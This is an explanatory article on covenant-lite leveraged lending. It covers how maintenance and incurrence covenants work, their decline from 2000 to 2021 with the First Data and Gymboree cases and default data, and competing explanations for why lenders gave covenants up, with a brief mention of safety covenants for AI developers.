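# Covenant-Lite Lending, the Erosion of Creditor Protections, and the Prospects for Safety Covenants in AI Finance

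## What a loan covenant does and what a covenant-lite loan leaves out

A covenant-lite loan does not require the borrower, a heavily indebted company, to pass regular tests of its financial health. Lenders to such companies once insisted on those tests. A borrower whose debt grew too large for its earnings broke the loan agreement even if it had paid all its interest on time, and the lenders could then press for changes early enough to limit their losses. Under a covenant-lite loan, they usually have to wait for a missed payment. The share of these loans in the US market for high-risk corporate loans rose from just over 10% in 2007 to more than 80% in 2020 (Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli, 2022, *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects*).

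Lenders could also require companies that develop AI systems or run data centers to operate safely as a condition of their loans, much as lenders once wrote limits on debt into loan agreements. Such a clause would have to survive competition among lenders, which most of the older financial tests did not.

### Who lends to indebted companies

A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that has a lot of debt and a credit rating below investment grade (BB+ or lower on S&P's scale). Many of the borrowers belong to private equity firms, which the loan market calls sponsors. According to PitchBook's *Leveraged Loan Primer*, debt supplies from half to more than three-quarters of the money in a typical buyout. The acquired company owes that debt, and the sponsor generally isn't liable for it.

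A bank, called the arranger, negotiates the terms with the borrower and then looks for other lenders, which it expects to hold most of the debt. It earns a fee of 1% to 5% of the loan amount if the borrower is leveraged.

The loan usually comes in two parts. The revolver is a credit line that the borrower can draw, repay and draw again, and banks tend to keep it. The borrower receives the term loan all at once, and nonbank investors buy most of it. The largest of these investors are collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), vehicles that buy many leveraged loans and pay for them by selling their own bonds. Holders of the safest bonds are paid first from the income. Mutual funds that invest ordinary savers' money in loans also buy a good deal, as do hedge funds, insurers and pension funds. Becker and Ivashina (2016), in *Covenant-Light Contracts and Creditor Coordination*, estimated that banks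 and finance companies accounted for only about 10–15% of leveraged lending, and perhaps less once they had sold some of their share.

In private credit, one fund or a small group of funds lends to the company without an arranging bank and keeps the loan instead of selling it to a wide market.

Most leveraged loans are first-lien loans. A lien is a legal claim on the borrower's property, and the borrower commonly pledges nearly everything it owns. If the company fails and its property sells for $400m, first-lien lenders with a claim of $500m take all of it, and second-lien lenders get nothing from the collateral. According to PitchBook, second-lien lenders charge a premium for this risk that starts at about two percentage points of interest a year and can exceed ten. A first lien determines who gets paid first after a failure, but it does little to stop the property from losing value beforehand.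 Lenders have relied on covenants to protect that value.

### Why lenders ask for promises

A covenant is a promise in a loan agreement to do or not do something, and breaking it gives the lenders rights. Smith and Warner (1979) gave the classic explanation of why lenders want such promises in *On financial contracting*, a study of bonds. They argued that once a company has risky debt, its shareholders can enrich themselves in ways that reduce the value of the whole company and of its debt.

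A hypothetical company has assets worth $520m and owes $500m. If it closed today, the lenders would be repaid in full and the owners would keep $20m. Instead, the owners stake the business on a project that is equally likely to leave it worth $800m or $200m. The average outcome is $500m, so the project destroys $20m of value on average. The owners still want it, because they would end up with either $300m or nothing, which averages $150m and is far more than $20m. The lenders' expected repayment falls from $500m to $350m, because they bear most of the loss if the project fails and get none of the gain if it succeeds.

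Owners can do the same thing more quietly by paying themselves a dividend out of borrowed money, or by selling a factory and keeping the cash.

Smith and Warner found that lenders' contracts restricted dividends and new financing rather than dictating which projects a company could take on, because such extensive control would cost too much. These restrictions gave shareholders more reason to run the company for the benefit of everyone with a claim on it. Borrowers can also benefit, since a lender without protection will want a higher rate.

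### Maintenance and incurrence covenants

The agreement behind a leveraged loan contains many covenants. Some are routine duties, such as supplying audited accounts and keeping the property insured. Others, called negative covenants, limit how much more the company may borrow, what it may sell, and how much it may pay its owners. Negative covenants usually come with allowances, or "baskets", which let the company do a certain amount of each thing without asking the lenders.

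Financial covenants require a company to meet a numerical limit. Most compare its debt or interest with its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA), a rough measure of the cash a business produces before it pays its lenders. A **maintenance covenant** is a financial test that the borrower must pass every quarter. An **incurrence covenant** applies only when the borrower takes a named step, such as borrowing more, paying a dividend or buying another company. Both can use the same ratio and limit. A covenant-lite loan has incurrence covenants but no maintenance covenant for the benefit of its lenders.

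Suppose a company owes $500m and has EBITDA of $100m. Its debt is 5.0 times EBITDA, and its loan agreement requires that ratio to stay below 6.5. If the company then loses a large customer and EBITDA falls to $75m, the ratio rises to 6.67 and breaches the covenant, even though the company has borrowed nothing more and paid no dividend.

If the limit is a maintenance covenant, the company is in breach at the next quarterly test, because EBITDA has fallen below about $76.9m, a drop of 23%. This is called a technical default, a default on something other than a payment. The lenders can now refuse to lend any more under the revolver. They can also accelerate the loan, which means declaring the whole $500m due at once, and seize the collateral if the company cannot pay. The sponsor sometimes has the right to repair the breach by putting in its own money, which is called an equity cure. Here, using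 a little over $12.5m to repay debt would bring the ratio back under 6.5.

If the limit is an incurrence covenant, the company does not default just by exceeding it. Suppose interest is $45m a year. The company can still pay that out of $75m of EBITDA, and the lenders would have no default to act on even if EBITDA fell to $60m next quarter and the ratio reached 8.3. The covenant does bar the company from certain steps, such as a large new borrowing, unless it would pass the test afterwards or the lenders agree. But this restriction often has a gap. PitchBook describes clauses in covenant-lite loans that let a borrower add a fixed amount of debt, $100m in its example, however high the ratio already is. Such a clause would let the company raise its debt to $600m, 8.0 times EBITDA of $75m, without breaching any covenant.

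Lenders with a maintenance covenant get their rights when EBITDA falls below $76.9m, while lenders without one must wait until the company can no longer pay the $45m of interest. A company with cash in the bank or an undrawn revolver can delay that for a long time.

### What lenders do with a breach

Lenders seldom use acceleration. A company that has just lost a quarter of its earnings does not have $500m to hand, so demanding immediate repayment would probably bankrupt it, and the lenders might then recover less than if they had waited. Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano (2018), in *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence*, note that most breaches end in renegotiation and that creditors rarely need to carry out the threat.

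The lenders normally grant a waiver, an agreement to excuse the breach for a fixed period. A simple majority, by amount lent, can usually approve it. In return, they may ask for a fee, a higher margin (the interest charged above a benchmark rate), a partial repayment, more collateral, or tighter limits on what the company can do. In the example, they might excuse the next four tests for a fee of half a percent ($2.5m) and another percentage point of interest ($5m a year), and forbid dividends until the ratio is back under 6.0.

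Such negotiations used to be common. *Control Rights and Capital Structure* (Roberts and Sufi, 2009) used company filings to find that more than a quarter of US listed companies breached a financial covenant at some point between 1996 and 2005. In a random sample of those companies, one in three reported that its lenders had responded by cutting the credit line, raising the margin or demanding more collateral. Only 4% had left their lenders within two quarters. This suggests that the lenders had considerable bargaining power, because a borrower that could find better terms elsewhere would presumably have left.

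Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, found that acquisitions, investment, debt and payouts to shareholders all fell immediately after a company violated a covenant, and that more chief executives lost their jobs. Operating results and share prices then improved, and Nini and colleagues concluded that creditors' actions raised the value of the average company in breach. But a company that fails a financial test is already in trouble and might well have cut back without pressure from creditors. Roberts and Sufi addressed this objection for borrowing by comparing companies on either side of a known covenant limit, while controlling for how far each was from it. Net new debt still fell by about 0.6% of assets per quarter after a breach.

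Griffin, Nini and Smith (2023), in *Losing Control?*, read the filings that followed each new covenant violation between 1997 and 2019. In slightly more than half of the cases, they found no higher interest rate, smaller credit line, forced repayment, or forced sale of assets or raising of capital. They treat these cases as false alarms. The companies involved were healthier on average than the rest, with more cash and with debt at 32% of assets rather than 41%. Lenders seem to have used breaches to examine borrowers, then mostly left the sound ones alone. All these studies cover companies that file accounts with the US securities regulator, though. Sponsor-owned borrowers are the core of the leveraged loan market, and many of them do not file.

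### What a covenant-lite loan still contains

The name "covenant-lite" is misleading. Becker and Ivashina point out that these loans have no fewer covenants than other loans but lack continuous enforcement. Borrowers must still report and insure, and they still face limits on debt, liens, asset sales and dividends, with baskets for each.

Incurrence tests also affect how companies behave. Bräuning and colleagues collected covenant terms by hand from leveraged loan agreements and compared companies just above and just below the limits. When a company crossed an incurrence limit, its investment rate dropped by about 1.8 percentage points, and its debt fell by about 2.7% of assets. Crossing the limit did not put the company in breach, but its owners could no longer take out dividends or borrow freely until the company brought the ratio down.

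Both figures are larger than the ones for companies that broke a maintenance covenant (0.9 points and 1.6%), so covenant-lite loans do seem to constrain borrowers. But Bräuning and colleagues warn against a direct comparison, and the gap doesn't show that incurrence covenants work better. Where a loan carries both tests, the maintenance limit is the looser one, so a company that reaches it has often cut its investment already. Much of their data also comes from the pandemic, although the result held when they compared companies within the same industry. The safer reading is that an incurrence covenant restrains a company that wants to take a restricted action. It gives lenders no say when the company plans no such action, or when the trouble is the business itself.

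### Two borderline cases

High-yield bonds, which are issued by companies with the same low credit ratings, have always had incurrence covenants and no maintenance covenants. An ordinary high-yield bond is therefore as "lite" in its covenants as any covenant-lite loan. The label is applied to loans and not bonds because it describes the removal of maintenance covenants, which loans used to contain and bonds never did. Anyone who thinks that lending without maintenance covenants is reckless in itself has to explain why investors have bought bonds on these terms for decades.

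Many loan agreements are harder to classify because they combine a term loan that has no maintenance covenant with a revolver that has one, often a test that applies only once the company has drawn a good part of the line. These loans are usually still called covenant-lite. Bräuning and colleagues, for instance, count a loan as covenant-lite if Leveraged Commentary & Data, which tracks these loans, gives that label to any of its term loans. The label also makes sense for the term loan's holders, since they can't enforce the revolver's test.

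GlobalCapital, a trade publication on the capital markets, described how companies drew on their revolvers in the first weeks of the pandemic, saw that they would fail their covenant tests, and asked the few banks behind each credit line for waivers. The banks agreed in return for some mix of fees, limits on dividends and minimum cash balances. The funds that held the term loans had no vote on the waivers or their terms.

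## How maintenance covenants disappeared from leveraged loans

Covenant-lite loans, which have no maintenance covenants, made up roughly 1% of the leveraged loan market in 2000, according to S&P Global reporter Latour (2021). Between January and early October 2021, they made up a record 91% of new institutional loans. That figure covers term loans sold to funds and excludes revolvers.

Covenant-lite lending took off in 2006, stopped in 2008 and started again at the end of 2009. The second wave was much larger than the first.

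### The first wave

Before the early 2000s, banks gave covenant-lite terms only to their strongest borrowers, according to ABL Advisor's *Expectations for Recovery on Covenant-Lite Loans in the Middle Market* (2019). RealClearMarkets' *The Default Crisis That Never Happened. Will It?* (2011), citing the rating agency S&P, puts covenant-lite lending at $32bn from 1997 to 2006, most of it in 2006. Lenders then made $97bn of these loans in the first six months of 2007.

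Nearly all of that money paid for buyouts. *Lender Control and the Role of Private Equity Group Reputation* (Demiroglu and James, 2007) cites another S&P count, limited to buyouts, which shows no covenant-lite loans in 2000 and 203, worth over $93bn, in the first half of 2007. Covenant-lite loans reached 25% of all leveraged loan issuance in the second quarter of 2007, which Becker and Ivashina identify as the peak of the first wave.

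The covenant-lite share of outstanding bank debt rose almost as fast. In the Wall Street Journal article *'Covenant-Lite' Loans Face Heavy Hits*, Lattman (2009) reported that it had grown from about 1% at the start of 2006 to almost 19%. The buyers of the chipmaker Freescale, the department store chain Neiman Marcus and the caterer Aramark had all used covenant-lite loans.

The largest buyouts got covenant-lite terms most often, but by early 2007 sponsors were also regularly getting them for deals worth $500m to $1.5bn, according to *Dusting Off Financial Covenants*, an article in the private equity trade magazine Buyouts. Terms on smaller deals never became as loose.

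Demiroglu and James studied 181 buyouts of listed US companies between 1997 and August 2007 and found that financial covenants became fewer and looser after 2002. The most reputable private equity sponsors had the fewest and loosest covenants, and they also paid lower interest margins. Sponsors' share of buyouts was growing at the same time. Management buyouts, in which a company's own executives buy it without a private equity firm, fell from about half of the buyouts in the sample between 1997 and 2003 to 13% between 2004 and mid-2007.

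### First Data, 2007

In April 2007 the private equity firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts (KKR) agreed to buy First Data, a card payment processor, for about $26bn. It planned to pay with $24bn of debt, ten times First Data's cash flow. That multiple was 40% above the average for recent buyouts, according to Institutional Investor's *Done deals awaiting authorization*.

KKR, the sponsor of the First Data buyout, asked for the covenant-lite terms. *First Data LBO puts Wall Street firms in vise* (InvestmentNews) reported that KKR was trying to raise $14bn of covenant-lite loans and initially offered lenders 2.5 percentage points above LIBOR, the benchmark interest rate of the time. Seven banks, led by Credit Suisse and Citigroup, had promised to lend the money themselves if investors wouldn't. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in the finance blog Calculated Risk's *First Data Deal Crunch Time* (2007),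 described this promise, which left the banks with most of the risk if investors turned against the terms.

In the summer of 2007, losses on mortgage debt frightened investors away from risky lending. In July an $18bn loan for KKR's buyout of the British pharmacy group Alliance Boots fell through when investors balked at its covenant-lite terms, according to Euromoney's *Crunch time for LBOs*. The banks financing KKR's buyout of First Data claimed that they would lose as much as $1.5bn if KKR didn't change the terms, domain-b (2007) reported.

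In September, KKR conceded a covenant on First Data's loans. *KKR's loan concession may kill First Data bond sale*, a Reuters report in International Business Times, called this a rare move, citing an unnamed source. KKR would not discuss the details. Its reason for conceding isn't obvious, since the banks had already promised the money, but one plausible reason is that KKR would need the same banks for its next buyout.

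On 17 September the banks offered investors a first $5bn of the loan. The loan now had a covenant limiting First Data's ratio of debt to earnings, and the banks were selling it at a 4% discount. Euromoney's *Leveraged Loans* reported that the new terms could cost the banks nearly $200m. The interest margin was 2.75 points, only a quarter of a point above KKR's initial offer, but Euromoney estimated that it was probably half a point more than First Data would have paid before the market froze.

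First Data's *Form 8-K* (2007), a report to the US securities regulator, confirms the margin and the covenant. An extra quarter of a percentage point on the company's $13bn of term loans came to $32.5m a year in interest.

Investors bought $9.4bn of the loans, nearly double what the banks had set out to sell, according to another Wall Street Journal report quoted in Calculated Risk's *First Data* (2007). The banks still held most of the $24bn. First Data had also taken out $9bn of interim loans in place of the high-yield bonds it had planned to sell.

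Lenders thus got the covenant back along with a better price. Because both changed at once, the deal doesn't show how much investors would have paid for the covenant alone.

### Collapse and return

Lenders made no new covenant-lite loans in 2008. Many people in the market thought it would be years before anyone made one again, according to Practical Law The Journal (2011). But Becker and Ivashina found at least two borrowers with new covenant-lite loans in the last quarter of 2009, and lending picked up from 2010.

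One borrower was Gymboree, a children's clothing retailer that the sponsor Bain Capital had bought for $1.8bn in November 2010. Within about three months, the company announced that it would replace an $820m term loan with another of the same size. Fortune's *Banks bring back bubble era terms for corporate loans* (2011) reported that the only substantive difference would be the lack of maintenance covenants. By that account, Gymboree's lenders were getting nothing substantial for giving up their covenants, whereas First Data's lenders had received a covenant, a discount and a higher margin in 2007.

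By the end of 2012, the covenant-lite share of new loans had passed its 2007 peak. In the first quarter of 2014, covenant-lite loans were 43% of new leveraged loans by number and 54% by dollar volume, so they were larger on average than loans with maintenance covenants.

Later figures come from sources that don't all count the same thing. S&P Global Ratings' *Highlighting Data On Loan Covenants And Ultimate Recovery Rates* (2018) covers new institutional loans in 2017. *A Covenant-Lite Refresher* (2019), by Goodison and Wagner of Paul Weiss, a law firm that advises sponsors, gives the covenant-lite share of US leveraged loans in 2018. The table separates new loans from loans outstanding because new lending takes years to change the make-up of the whole market.

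| Period | Covenant-lite share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New loans** | | | |
| 2000 | about 1% | the leveraged loan market | Latour |
| 2007, second quarter | 25% | leveraged loan issuance | Becker and Ivashina |
| 2008 | none | leveraged loan issuance | Becker and Ivashina |
| 2014, first quarter | 43% | leveraged loans, by number | Becker and Ivashina |
| 2014, first quarter | 54% | leveraged loans, by volume | Becker and Ivashina |
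| 2015 | 70% | leveraged loans | Becker and Ivashina |
| 2017 | 75% | institutional loans | S&P Global Ratings |
| 2018 | 85% | US leveraged loans | Goodison and Wagner |
| 2021, to 4 October | 91% | institutional loans | Latour |
| **Loans outstanding** | | | |
| Start of 2006 | about 1% | bank debt | Lattman |
| March 2009 | almost 19% | bank debt | Lattman |
| August 2019 | close to 80% | leveraged loans, by face value | Goodison and Wagner |
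| October 2021 | 86% | leveraged loans, a $1.3tn market | Latour |

These differences are too small to explain the upward trend, but they may explain small changes from one row to the next. Part of the rise from 70% to 75%, for example, could be due to counting only institutional loans instead of all leveraged loans, since bank-held loans are more likely to keep their covenants.

Goodison and Wagner also give a volume of $911bn as the total for 2018, but this looks more like the amount outstanding. Their August 2019 figure of $940bn would be about 80% of a market of just under $1.2tn.

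In September 2025 the rating agency Moody's described the number of loans with maintenance covenants as "small and shrinking", according to InvestmentNews' *Private equity leans on weaker credit safeguards, Moody's says* (2025). This suggests the share has stayed near its 2021 level, though it isn't a measurement. Moody's, like most of the market, counts a loan as covenant-lite if its only test applies when the revolver is heavily drawn.

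### From strong borrowers to single-B companies

The borrowers also changed. Becker and Ivashina, using data from 2001 to 2014, noted that covenant-lite loans tended to go to better-quality companies. Loans to sponsor-owned companies were more likely than others to lack maintenance covenants, but the loans for most large buyouts in that period still had them.

Mondaq's *CLO 1.0 vs. 2.0*, a legal commentary on CLOs, reports that S&P was already concerned that covenant-lite loans were going to borrowers with weaker credit than in the past. By early February 2018, covenant-lite loans were 85% of that year's new institutional loans to companies rated B. A B rating is below BB on S&P's scale and means that the company can pay its debts for now but would probably struggle if business turned bad. The covenant-lite share of all institutional loans in 2017 was 75%, so B-rated companies no longer had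 a harder time getting covenant-lite terms than other borrowers.

Covenant-lite lending also spread in buyouts. Latour reported that the covenant-lite share of buyout loans in 2021 was even higher than the 91% for institutional loans as a whole. According to Moody's 2025 report, private equity firms own almost three-quarters of the rated companies with covenant-lite loans.

Private credit was slower to drop maintenance covenants. Most private loans still had them in 2021, according to Latour's sources. But in October of that year, the postage company Stamps.com borrowed $2.6bn without them to fund its purchase by the sponsor Thoma Bravo. It was the largest "unitranche" on record, a loan that combines what would otherwise be senior and junior loans.

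### Defaults in 2008–2009 and 2020

When the first wave ended, many people expected covenant-lite borrowers to default in large numbers. By March 2009 two of the best-known were in trouble. Momentive, a silicones maker owned by the sponsor Apollo, had lost $997m in 2008 and owed $3.9bn. Clear Channel, a radio company, had to pay more than $1bn a year in interest.

Lattman called both companies' loans covenant-lite but also reported that both had covenants they might break. Clear Channel's secured debt could not exceed 9.5 times EBITDA, and the ratio stood at 6.4 at the end of 2008. EBITDA would have had to fall by about a third to breach the limit. Moody's nonetheless saw a "high probability" of a breach that year. A loan with such a regular test isn't covenant-lite in the strict sense, and loose use of the term makes early default counts harder to interpret.

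The expected mass defaults did not happen. In 2009 the default rate was 5.19% for covenant-lite loans and 10.81% for loans with maintenance covenants, according to ABL Advisor, citing the blog UPFINA. This comparison is weak evidence that going without covenants did no harm. According to the same article, lenders had traditionally reserved covenant-lite terms for their strongest borrowers, who would have defaulted less often under any contract. There were also few such loans, so a handful of failures could have changed the rate. In the view of the LSTA, the US loan market's trade association, too few covenant-lite loans had defaulted before 2016 to show whether lenders recovered less on them.

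Other figures cast doubt on the idea that covenant-lite borrowers were only half as likely to default. Moody's (2017) reported that 12% of covenant-lite loans defaulted within three years on average, down from 18% three years earlier, presumably because the earlier figure gave more weight to loans from 2006 and 2007. CreditSights' *Up-tiering Liquidity Management Transactions, Recoveries and Broader Context* gives a cumulative default rate of 15.3% from 2007 to 2009 for all the loans in an index run by Fitch. The two measures cover different loans and years, so they can't show that covenant-lite borrowers did worse than the market.

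Demiroglu and James had found earlier, in a small group of buyouts, that companies with more financial covenants were less likely to fall into financial distress within three years. Companies with reputable sponsors were also less likely to become distressed, though they tended to have fewer covenants. Studies that ignore who owns the borrower can therefore make a lack of covenants look safer than it is.

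By the next downturn, most leveraged loans were covenant-lite. According to Goodison and Wagner, covenant-lite loans made up over 70% of the loans that defaulted in the year to September 2019. They also made up close to 80% of all outstanding loans, so if anything they defaulted slightly less often than the rest.

During the pandemic, the default rate on the main US loan index rose from 1.39% at the end of 2019 to 3.83% at the end of 2020, LSTA (2021) reported. Fitch's figure was 4.5%. These rates also cover loans with maintenance covenants, but they put a rough ceiling on the covenant-lite rate. If every defaulted loan in the 3.83% had been covenant-lite, and such loans made up 80% of the index, about 4.8% of them would have defaulted. The dollar amount of defaults was nearly as high as in the financial crisis, but the rate was far lower because the market had grown so much.

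In 2020, 193 companies asked lenders to waive covenants, compared with 186 in 2009. Most of the 2020 requests concerned revolvers and other bank-held loans, because many institutional loans had no maintenance covenants to waive.

Supporters of covenant-lite lending saw 2020 as evidence in its favour. GlobalCapital's *Cov-lite has gone pretty well so far* argued that lenders to a closed restaurant chain or an empty shopping centre would have gained little by taking control sooner. But it conceded that the data would probably never settle the question, because the pandemic wiped out healthy businesses' revenues overnight, whereas an ordinary downturn hurts companies with too much debt.

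## Why lenders gave the covenants up

The simplest explanation for the disappearance of maintenance covenants is that lenders would all have done better by keeping them, but any lender that insisted on them risked losing the borrower to one that didn't.

Suppose two lenders are competing for the same borrower. Each can insist on a covenant or drop it, and each lender's profit depends on what both choose.

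| | B insists | B drops the covenant |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 0, B earns 6 |
| **A drops the covenant** | A earns 6, B earns 0 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If B keeps the covenant, A earns 6 by dropping it and 5 by keeping it. If B drops it, A earns 3 by dropping it too and nothing by keeping it. A therefore drops the covenant whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each earns 3, though each would have earned 5 if both had kept the covenant. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

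But lenders compete for deal after deal, so the threat of retaliation might keep them from dropping the covenant. Suppose both insist on it until one drops it, after which neither ever insists again. If a lender values each deal at a fraction *d* of the one before it, insisting forever is worth 5/(1 − *d*), while dropping the covenant now is worth 6 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*). Insisting is at least as good whenever *d* is a third or more, so two reasonably patient lenders could both keep insisting.

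Ten lenders would find it much harder to keep insisting on covenants. If they shared the same total profits, each would earn 1 by insisting and 0.6 after cooperation collapsed, while the first to drop the covenants might still earn 6. Insisting would then be more profitable only if *d* were above about 0.93. By mid-2014, 316 groups of investors were buying leveraged loans, according to Becker and Ivashina.

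### Keeping a covenant by charging less

The game leaves out the interest rate. A lender can offer a cheaper loan in exchange for keeping the covenant, which is the main objection to the idea that competition alone destroyed maintenance covenants.

Suppose a covenant on a $500m loan would save the lender an average of $2.5m a year in losses, and the borrower would pay up to $1.5m a year to avoid it. If one lender offers the loan without the covenant at a margin of 4.5 percentage points, a rival can keep the covenant and charge 4.1 points, which is $2m a year less. The borrower saves that $2m and accepts a covenant it would have paid $1.5m to avoid. The rival gives up $2m in interest but avoids an average of $2.5m in losses. Both are $0.5m a year better off than under the covenant-lite offer, so the covenant survives.

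If the covenant cost the borrower $3.5m a year, the lender could not afford a rate cut large enough to persuade the borrower to accept it. But the covenant would then be worth less to the lender than it cost the borrower, so together they would lose nothing by dropping it. This calculation leaves out any benefit to outsiders, such as the company's suppliers or workers.

The argument fails if lenders misjudge what a covenant is worth. A lender that believed the covenant saved it only $1m a year would cut the interest by no more than that, and a borrower who wanted at least $1.5m a year to accept the covenant would refuse. In 2019 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, saw some evidence that investors weren't fully pricing in certain changes that weakened creditor protection.

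Borrowers weigh covenants alongside price. A presentation by Herpfer on competition between banks quotes Jeff Speed, a finance executive at Disney, who said the company chose Chase because its pricing was competitive, it agreed to underwrite the full amount, and it would let Disney keep investing "without burdensome covenants".

Proving that looser terms win business is harder, because an over-optimistic bank may lend more and also ask for fewer covenants without one causing the other. *Do Banks Compete on Non-Price Terms?* gets around this problem by using a clarification that US regulators issued in November 2014, which curbed covenant-lite lending by banks but didn't apply to nonbank lenders. According to the study, borrowers that cared most about their relationship with the bank would stay, while those that cared most about flexibility would leave for lenders that could still offer covenant-lite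 terms. A lower rate can compensate the borrowers that stay, so price and covenants would trade off against each other much as the objection supposes, but only for some borrowers.

A decade later, lenders were still giving up covenants to win business, according to Moody's analysts who sampled more than a hundred leveraged loans from 2024 and 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Dealmaking Competition Erodes Junk Loans' Last Line of Defense*, 2026).

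Competition therefore explains how lenders came to give up maintenance covenants, but a lender gives up only protections it thinks it can do without. Either the covenants had become worth less to lenders than they cost borrowers, or lenders undervalued them.

### Yields that investors can see

In his speech *Overheating in Credit Markets* (2013), Jeremy Stein, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave a reason to suspect that lenders undervalued covenants. When interest rates are low, some investors "reach for yield" by buying riskier assets. A fund's investors can see its yield, and the benchmarks they use to judge the manager include it. Control rights are harder to see, and no benchmark includes them. A manager may therefore give up a covenant for a slightly higher yield, even if the covenant is worth more than the extra yield.

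In the $500m example, a fund that accepted an extra $1.5m a year for giving up protection worth $2.5m would be making a bad trade. But it would report the extra income every quarter, while the losses would mostly come in a downturn, perhaps after the manager had left.

Becker and Ivashina found that margins on leveraged loans stayed well above their historic levels while covenants were disappearing. This is consistent with Stein's argument, as margins might stay high if investors were accepting weaker terms in return for income. They also tested more directly for an overheated market, using the number of days new loans took to sell, the price at which they first traded, and several measures of credit conditions. None of these explained the covenant-lite share well once they accounted for how much money was flowing into loan funds. They don't claim to have refuted Stein, because investors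 chasing yield may have supplied that money.

Davydenko, Elkamhi and Salerno (2020), in *When Are Financial Covenants Relevant?*, go further and reject the yield explanation. They compared returns on leveraged loans with returns on investment-grade bonds between January 2000 and July 2020, and found that the gap didn't widen when more new loans were covenant-lite. This is a weak test. Stein's argument implies that investors received higher promised yields, but their eventual returns need not have been higher if they underestimated their losses. Bond prices also swing with interest rates far more than loan prices do, which would easily hide a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point.

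Lenders' recent experience also affects what they ask for. According to Prilmeier and Stulz (2019), in *Securities Laws, Bank Monitoring, and the Choice Between Cov-lite Loans and Bonds*, Murfin (2012) found that banks that had recently suffered defaults wrote tighter covenants, and he thought the defaults had made them doubt their ability to pick borrowers. This finding suggests that lenders relax after a run of good years.

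Davydenko and colleagues measured strictness using Murfin's method, which estimates a borrower's chance of breaching at least one covenant. Average strictness fell from 2000 to 2017, apart from a brief rise during and just after the financial crisis. Most of the fall came from loans that had no maintenance covenants. Where lenders kept the covenants, they set them about as strictly as before. This looks more like a decision that some loans should have no maintenance covenants than like complacency, which would presumably have led lenders to loosen covenants everywhere.

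### Too many lenders to renegotiate

A breached covenant is useful mainly because it starts a negotiation. One bank can negotiate with a borrower easily, but a hundred funds have to agree among themselves first, and many of them know little about the company. The Treasurer (2007), a magazine for corporate finance staff, reported that lenders in large syndicates (groups of lenders that share a loan) didn't always have the resources to answer a waiver request promptly. Loan agreements had begun to include "snooze you lose" clauses, which typically disregard the vote of a lender that fails to reply in time. The magazine suggested that a covenant-lite loan might make sense for such a group.

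Becker and Ivashina make the same argument with data from 2001 to 2014. They cite Fidelity's Total Bond Fund, where a team of four managed 2,453 bonds in December 2014, as an example of how thinly fund managers' attention can be spread. Investors may also want different things. CLO managers typically earn most from the riskiest slice of their vehicle, so they may prefer to put off a restructuring and hope for a recovery. Mutual fund managers have no such reason to wait, and their investors can withdraw money.

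The investors in leveraged loans changed between 2000 and 2013. The number of fund managers in the market grew from 74 in 2000 to 307 in 2007, nearly halved after the financial crisis, and recovered by the end of 2013. Mutual funds held about 10% of new loans in 2006 and 27% by the end of 2013.

Becker and Ivashina first tested a rival idea, that borrowers had come to want covenant-lite loans more. Companies might have learned from the crisis how much trouble a covenant could cause. In a 2014 Forbes article, Steve Trollope, the finance chief of CoGen Power Solutions, objected to covenants that would limit him just when he needed flexibility. If borrowers like him had caused the change, they should have been paying more and more to go without covenants.

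After the recession, companies that switched from a loan with maintenance covenants to a covenant-lite one at first paid about 0.7 percentage points more a year than companies that kept their covenants. By the second half of the period studied, which ended in 2014, they paid nothing extra. On a $500m loan, the extra charge fell from about $3.5m a year to zero. In a separate comparison of new loans, adjusted for size, rating and purpose, it fell by about half a percentage point. If borrower demand had been the main cause, the charge would have risen, so lenders must have become more willing to do without covenants.

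Covenant-lite lending also rose and fell with the money reaching institutional investors. The covenant-lite share had a correlation of 0.68 with CLO issuance and 0.48 with flows into loan mutual funds. Together, the two accounted for about half of the variation in the share over time. Monthly CLO issuance one standard deviation above average was associated with a covenant-lite share 7.8 percentage points higher.

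Some third factor that changed over the same years could still explain these patterns, so Becker and Ivashina compared loans made in the same month. The probability of covenant-lite terms was about 2 percentage points higher for each additional mutual fund in a syndicate and 1.7 points higher for each additional CLO. The number of funds mattered more than the share of the loan they held, as one would expect if the difficulty was getting many parties to agree. Covenant-lite terms were 25 points more likely where CLOs and mutual funds held similar stakes, so that neither could easily outvote the other.

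These comparisons don't show that having many holders causes covenants to disappear. The arranging bank writes the terms before it knows exactly who will buy the loan, and investors who don't want to monitor companies may seek out loans that don't require it. Becker and Ivashina warn against reading the results for individual loans as causal.

They did find reason to doubt that funds were accepting weaker terms of every kind. They scored the limits on debt, liens, payouts and asset sales in 355 loans as weak, average or strong. Loans with more CLO and mutual fund money had limits about as strong as other loans did. If funds had been willing to trade any protection for yield, these limits should have been weaker too. Funds seem to have given up mainly the covenant that would have required regular renegotiation, although the sample is too small and the scoring too coarse to be conclusive.

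A change in US tax law provides something closer to an experiment. In late 2012, TD 9599 reclassified syndicated loans as publicly traded debt, which reduced the tax cost to lenders of renegotiating them. Jiang, Kundu and Xu (2023), in *Monitoring with Small Stakes*, compared deals in which banks held an average of 22% of the loan with deals in which they held 71%. After the rule, covenants became more common and tighter in the deals with small bank stakes, relative to the others. Covenants tied to profits, such as limits on debt to EBITDA, changed the most. Lenders seem to want covenants more when renegotiation is cheaper.

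However, the deals with small bank stakes typically combine a covenant-lite term loan with a bank revolver that has maintenance covenants. The tax change is thus better evidence about banks than about the funds that hold the term loans. The covenant-lite share of new loans kept rising after 2012.

### Loans that are easier to sell

Maintenance covenants can make it harder for an arranging bank to sell a loan, because they give the lenders regular information about the company that outsiders don't have. Buyers then have to consider whether the seller knows of a problem. They have less reason to worry about this if nobody is monitoring the loan.

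Prilmeier and Stulz's 2019 paper found that covenant-lite loans were easier to trade. They began trading sooner after issue and at higher prices, changed hands more often, and had a smaller gap between dealers' buying and selling prices. The advantage was greater for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know least. Private companies also had reason to want covenant-lite loans, because these resemble bonds but don't require the borrower to register with the US securities regulator and publish regular accounts, as selling bonds to the public would. Companies replacing a bond were more likely to take out a covenant-lite loan than one with maintenance covenants.

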